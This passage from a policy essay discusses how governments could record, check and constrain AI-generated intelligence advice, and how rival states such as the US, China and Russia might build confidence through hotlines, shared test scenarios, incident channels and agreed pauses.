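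The directive's policy rules do not mention prompts, which is a significant gap because the wording of a request can sway the answer. A useful record would contain the prompt, the model version, the documents the model retrieved and every answer it gave. An inspector could then see whether an analyst had typed "I am convinced that they will attack", or had asked nine times and kept one reply.

Records help only if somebody examines them thoroughly, and Anthropic's search for break-ins showed that this is hard. A foreign spy who obtained a log of every question an intelligence service asks would also learn what the government fears. The watermark will no longer help readers tell reports apart once AI has influenced nearly all of them.

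### Writing the human assessment first

An analyst could write down a probability and a few reasons before opening the AI's assessment. This guards against automation bias, but neither Directive 203 nor Directive 505 requires it. The CIA's plan to have AI help draft key judgements would do the opposite, because analysts would see the AI's view while still forming their own.

Some experimental evidence supports making people think before they accept an AI's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to make meals healthier by swapping ingredients, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They tested three ways of making people think, including having them decide before seeing the advice. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately. People also liked them less, which suggests that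 busy analysts would look for ways to avoid them.

An agency could also use analysts' first judgements to check whether the AI's advice helps. If analysts moved towards the AI's answer on 40 routine questions and the move helped on only 20, they could have done about as well by ignoring the AI.

But an analyst's first judgement is not fully independent if AI has already chosen what the analyst reads. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that military AI systems increasingly determine which data count and how options reach commanders. An analyst who has read only the 50 reports that a model ranked highest may reach the same conclusion as the model without having seen it. Reading a random sample of the other reports would be a partial check. Doing this for every routine summary would waste time, so an agency would probably reserve it for judgements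 about a rival's intentions.

### Training and dissent

Directive 505 requires agencies to give their staff basic AI skills, and the June memorandum ordered a national security curriculum within 120 days. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reports that two months after that deadline, a defence intelligence training board was still working on "very basic" requirements. Such training may not be enough, since people with a little AI background were the most likely to follow the machine in the aircraft test.

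Trained staff also need to be able to object. Directive 505 requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace an AI system's findings "when appropriate". Directive 203 provides for an ombuds, a senior official who confidentially hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Analysts at the CIA and other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first, but can go straight to the ombuds if they think those procedures would expose them.

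Formal protection does little if objectors expect to lose their jobs. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that a campaign of firings and cancelled security clearances is teaching American intelligence officers to keep quiet. An analyst in that position might hesitate to contradict an AI assessment that senior officials liked.

Dissenters are not always right. In the missile gap debate, the Army and Navy estimated Soviet missile numbers more accurately than the CIA, but the Air Force was less accurate. This is a reason to show officials the disagreement and the arguments behind it, rather than automatically adopt the most cautious or most alarmed view. A government could ask a model to argue the minority case, since doing so could hurt an analyst's career. The government would still need analysts who might know, for example, that a source is unreliable.

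### Which rules are in force

The 2024 national security framework, which accompanied a memorandum by Biden, prohibited certain uses of AI, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. Its rules on advice barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. The framework also barred them from removing humans from steps critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

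Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's, along with the associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old policy outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed. The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable and forbids agencies to use it to embed ideological bias. It has no rule about how AI advice should present sources or uncertainty. A new governance policy and a classified annex, both due by early September, may contain one.

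Rescinding Biden's memorandum did not by itself cancel Directive 505, which still requires ODNI to base its risk rules on the 2024 framework. Those rules are the only part of the directive that applies to free public chatbots, so an analyst who asks one an unclassified question about a rival has the least protection. The directive's only guidance on slanted analysis is a reference to Directive 203, which ODNI wrote before today's language models existed.

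The Pentagon's best-known AI rule, Directive 3000.09, concerns human judgement over autonomous weapons. The White House ordered an update within 90 days. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Whatever definition officials choose, an AI system that wrongly convinces them that a rival is planning a war will not count as a weapon.

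Britain's defence ministry has had a mandatory AI policy, JSP 936, since November 2024. It covers AI across the armed forces and the ministry, including decision support. It does not govern MI6, which is outside the ministry. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. NATO's principles for responsible use of AI include reliability and the reduction of bias, but they are political commitments.

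| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Does it cover AI advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | Binds US intelligence agencies | Yes, when it enters an intelligence assessment |
| Directive 505 | Binds US intelligence agencies, though its risk rules cite a rescinded framework | Yes |
| 2024 framework | Rescinded | It did |
| June 2026 memorandum | Binds US national security agencies | In general terms |
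| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon | No |
| JSP 936 | Binds Britain's defence ministry | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Exempts military and national security uses | No |

"Binds" means that an agency's superiors can enforce the rule. The June memorandum expressly creates no right that an outsider could enforce in court.

### Oversight by legislatures

A president can replace a predecessor's memorandum in a day but needs Congress to repeal a law. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* sets out a statute that already requires the intelligence director to maintain policies on AI, including documentation and audits, but leaves most of their content to the director. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's testing and accountability requirements into law and to pay for independent evaluation.

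The yearly defence act is the obvious place to write such safeguards into law. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version for 2027 by mid-October. The December 8 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill. It includes a separate division on intelligence.

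Legislators can also investigate. ODNI must report to Congress on its reviews of intelligence assessments, and members with security clearances could ask for the prompts and discarded AI answers behind an alarming assessment. The Senate's study of Team B shows that such investigations can work, though it came out two years after the exercise. Legislators also depend on agencies for the evidence. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes relations between Congress and the Pentagon as full of public disagreements over the past year.

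### The cost in speed

Each of these safeguards takes time. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). When the Pentagon moved its AI office into its research branch, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* predicted new bureaucratic barriers like those that had held back AI before. Delay can also make assessments worse. If AI forecasts are now about as good as the best people's, an agency that takes two years to approve a system may rely on poorer estimates in the meantime.

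There are good reasons not to treat every use of AI alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) proposes stricter approval for riskier uses, with independent review and audit logs for uses such as military decision support. Under such a scheme, an agency could adopt a translation tool quickly, while a system that estimates whether a rival will attack would face more checks. An agency could also run a new system alongside its analysts for a year, recording the system's answers without acting on them. This would build a track record on routine questions before anyone relied on the system.

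The objection that checking causes delay is much weaker for decisions about armaments. Spending a week tracing an estimate to its sources adds only about 1 per cent to the length of a two-year purchase, far less time than is wasted by buying missiles against a threat that does not exist.

Officials don't have a week in a crisis, but they can do some of the work beforehand. The board noted that the officers in charge of Able Archer had received no guidance about what a change in Soviet thinking might mean. A short list of possible explanations, with the downsides already agreed, would have taken minutes to read. Governments could also decide in advance which steps, such as raising nuclear readiness, they will never take based only on an AI system's assessment. They would have to consider that this rule would sometimes delay a justified response.

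## Measures between rival states

A government can improve the advice it receives by acting alone, but it needs its rival's cooperation to establish facts that both sides accept, to show that a military exercise is only an exercise, or to gain time to check an alarm. American and Soviet leaders did some of this with satellites and hotlines while they still distrusted each other.

### Satellites and hotlines

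American satellites disproved the missile gap without Soviet consent. The 1972 arms treaties then made such spying legitimate, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. Later treaties let inspectors look more closely. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of an American national laboratory.

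The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year, though these stopped in 2020, and required both governments to exchange figures on their missiles and launchers. An AI system advising either government now has to estimate figures the other used to provide.

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. In the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Soviet officers could see American aircraft in the Mediterranean but not their purpose, and President Johnson used the hotline to explain that the aircraft were going to help a damaged American ship.

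A hotline is useless if nobody answers it or passes the message on. In 1995 Norway told Russia that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who raised an alarm that went up to President Boris Yeltsin. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Promises of human control

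Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons.

A later government can drop or narrow most of these promises, as Trump did when he rescinded Biden's 2024 framework. A policy statement that Congress passed in December 2024 still stands, but it calls for human action only in carrying out a nuclear decision, not in the steps that inform it.

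Xi Jinping and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but their countries cooperated little further on AI until 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the 2024 agreement by covering conventional as well as nuclear operations. But neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

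A president could keep all these promises and still order a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack. In March 2026, the commander of American nuclear forces said that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission because it helped analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them.

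### Declarations, summits and UN votes

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest of any international text to governing AI advice. It says states should train the people who use military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The State Department's description of military AI includes decision-support systems, so the clause presumably applies to an officer reading a machine's threat assessment. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether states provide the training.

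The first version also included a promise of human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The final version, nine months later, left that out. Similar wording returned in 2024 at the second summit on responsible military AI, in Seoul, where about 60 states endorsed it and China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China did.

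The United Nations General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI in general and, in December 2025, on AI in nuclear command systems. More than 100 states supported the nuclear resolution, but the United States and Russia voted against it. These resolutions are recommendations, so the states whose behaviour matters most can ignore them.

The UN has spent much longer on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. According to Stop Killer Robots, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on them. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that separate talks ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. CNA's article of the same title (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers left open whether the rules would be binding.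 Even a strict treaty on these weapons would not apply to a system that only writes intelligence estimates.

### The American and Chinese talks

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their governments use different names for the subject. The American statement, quoted beside the Chinese one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent expects the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

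In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The separation between the AI talks and military crisis communications may matter more for misjudged threats. The best-known American voice on the talks is the treasury secretary, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places an earlier round within trade consultations. The two armed forces are supposed to get a separate memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). If an AI system wrongly told Beijing that American bombers were preparing to attack, officials might lose time working out whom to call, because the error would be both an AI incident and a military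 crisis.

### Telling a rival how AI is used

Some researchers favour *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. For example, each state could tell its rivals what part AI plays in its threat assessments. It could disclose whether an AI system can raise an alarm without an analyst, and whether a person checks the system's sources before the alarm reaches a minister. This might help rivals tell a deliberate move from a malfunction.

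Governments have reasons to lie about their reliance on AI. A state may hide it because a rival that knew which system the state used could plant material for that system to find. The state may also want a provocation to look like a considered decision. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear counterattack if its leaders were dead, although announcing it might have helped to deter an attack.

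A state may exaggerate its reliance on AI to look more advanced than it is, or to make a rival fear that machines will respond before anyone can negotiate. It could also blame an AI malfunction for something it did on purpose.

A state's declaration that humans check its machine warnings carries little information. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival acts on such warnings without checking them. If careful states always make the declaration, and careless ones make it nine times in ten, hearing it lowers the chance only to 37.5 per cent. A demonstration would be more informative. The rival could invite foreign officers to an exercise in which its staff receive a false machine warning and have to find the mistake, though it would presumably choose its best staff.

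### Shared test scenarios

Rivals could also test AI models on the same imaginary crises. They could start with the nuclear scenarios that Jensen and colleagues have released, which don't retell particular historical crises, and adopt the same testing method.

Testing commercial models would reveal no secrets, and it could show both governments that a popular model makes nuclear threats too readily. The results would be less informative about the systems the governments actually use. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, so a rival would need to know which model was giving the advice. A developer can also train a model on published questions, but each government could avoid this problem by bringing new scenarios to every meeting.

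Tests of the AI system that actually advises a state would be more useful but much harder to agree on, because a rival could exploit the results. If American officials learned that a Chinese system classified a certain naval movement as a bluff, they could avoid that movement when they wanted Beijing to take them seriously, or use it to disguise an attack.

### Incident channels and agreed pauses

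A warning sent through an incident channel works best when it comes with an action that the rival can see. If a state sends the message "our system has malfunctioned and the aircraft are returning to base", the rival would have no reason to believe that the system malfunctioned, but satellites and radar can confirm that the aircraft turned back. Chris Meserole, whom Fujimoto and Benz cite, argues that an AI accident that looks like aggression would be very hard to de-escalate. States usually clear up misunderstandings by showing each other evidence, and a state has little to show if its own engineers can't explain why its model failed.

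*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) advises Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking to each other before they need to. Regular test messages would at least show that someone answers.

Rivals could also promise to pause before acting on a machine's warning. Giving officers permission to wait is safer than relying on them to disobey, as Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983. The Soviet early-warning system had reported five incoming American missiles, and Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning up. Instead, he correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

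A pause is useful if it leaves time for an independent check. In the earlier example of a warning system, only 16 per cent of the warnings were right. Suppose a second, equally accurate system assesses the same case using different evidence. If it also gives a warning, the chance that the rival is preparing an attack rises to about 78 per cent, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

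Missiles take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so an agreed pause before launching under attack would have to be very short, and an aggressor might plan around it. Pausing before slower steps, such as moving bombers or calling up troops, would be less risky. Each side would benefit from its own pause even if the other broke its promise, unless an attack really was coming.

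### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Banning one use of an AI model would not remove anything that an inspector could count, because the same model may both assess a rival's intentions and translate newspapers. Engineers can also copy a model in minutes and run it in any suitable data centre, whereas a missile is large and a state needs months and a factory to replace it.

Inspectors could record a *cryptographic hash* of the model's file, a short code that changes if even one number in the model changes. A matching code on a later visit would show that the file was the same. The match would not show whether officials had used that model, what documents they had given it or how they had worded the question. Even an inspector with full access could not reliably tell whether the model exaggerated threats, because methods for reading a model's internal workings are too immature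 for experts to agree on the results.

The prompts and source documents would be the best evidence of how a state uses its AI adviser, but they could also reveal the names of its spies. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side often expose too much about the other.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take the lead on these problems, since diplomats and weapons inspectors do not have the tools. They propose research into which parts of a system, such as its code, training data or logs, states could open to inspection without giving away secrets. They also suggest monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI, because computers are physical objects, as missiles are. They hypothesize that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI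 generally, but nobody has tested this. The hypothesis looks weak for advisory systems, because a model needs little computing power to write a biased estimate that leads a government to buy a hundred missiles.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and still has no formal inspection system. Fujimoto and Benz say this is because many private companies are involved, the research is spread worldwide and most of it also has peaceful uses. All of this applies to AI, which also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Rivals that believed its promise were less safe than they would have been without one, and a government that trusted a false account of its rival's AI could make the same mistake.

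Some critics argue that arms control cannot remove the conflicts of interest that cause wars, or that it may make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. In Jervis's deterrence model, an aggressive state would sign a pause agreement and use the time to prepare.

The objection is strong against a treaty limiting AI advice. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building may have to come first. The objection is weaker against measures that don't depend on trust. A rival can watch an announced exercise and check whether it matches the announcement. A state also has a selfish reason to want humans in charge on the other side, because a false alarm there could get its own cities destroyed.

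The most useful agreements may not mention AI. If Washington and Moscow resumed exchanging figures on their launchers and inspecting them, analysts and models on both sides would have better numbers to work from, whichever software they used. Agreed numbers would make it harder for a mistaken model, or an official who wants to sell missiles, to produce another false missile gap, though they would not reveal what either government intended.
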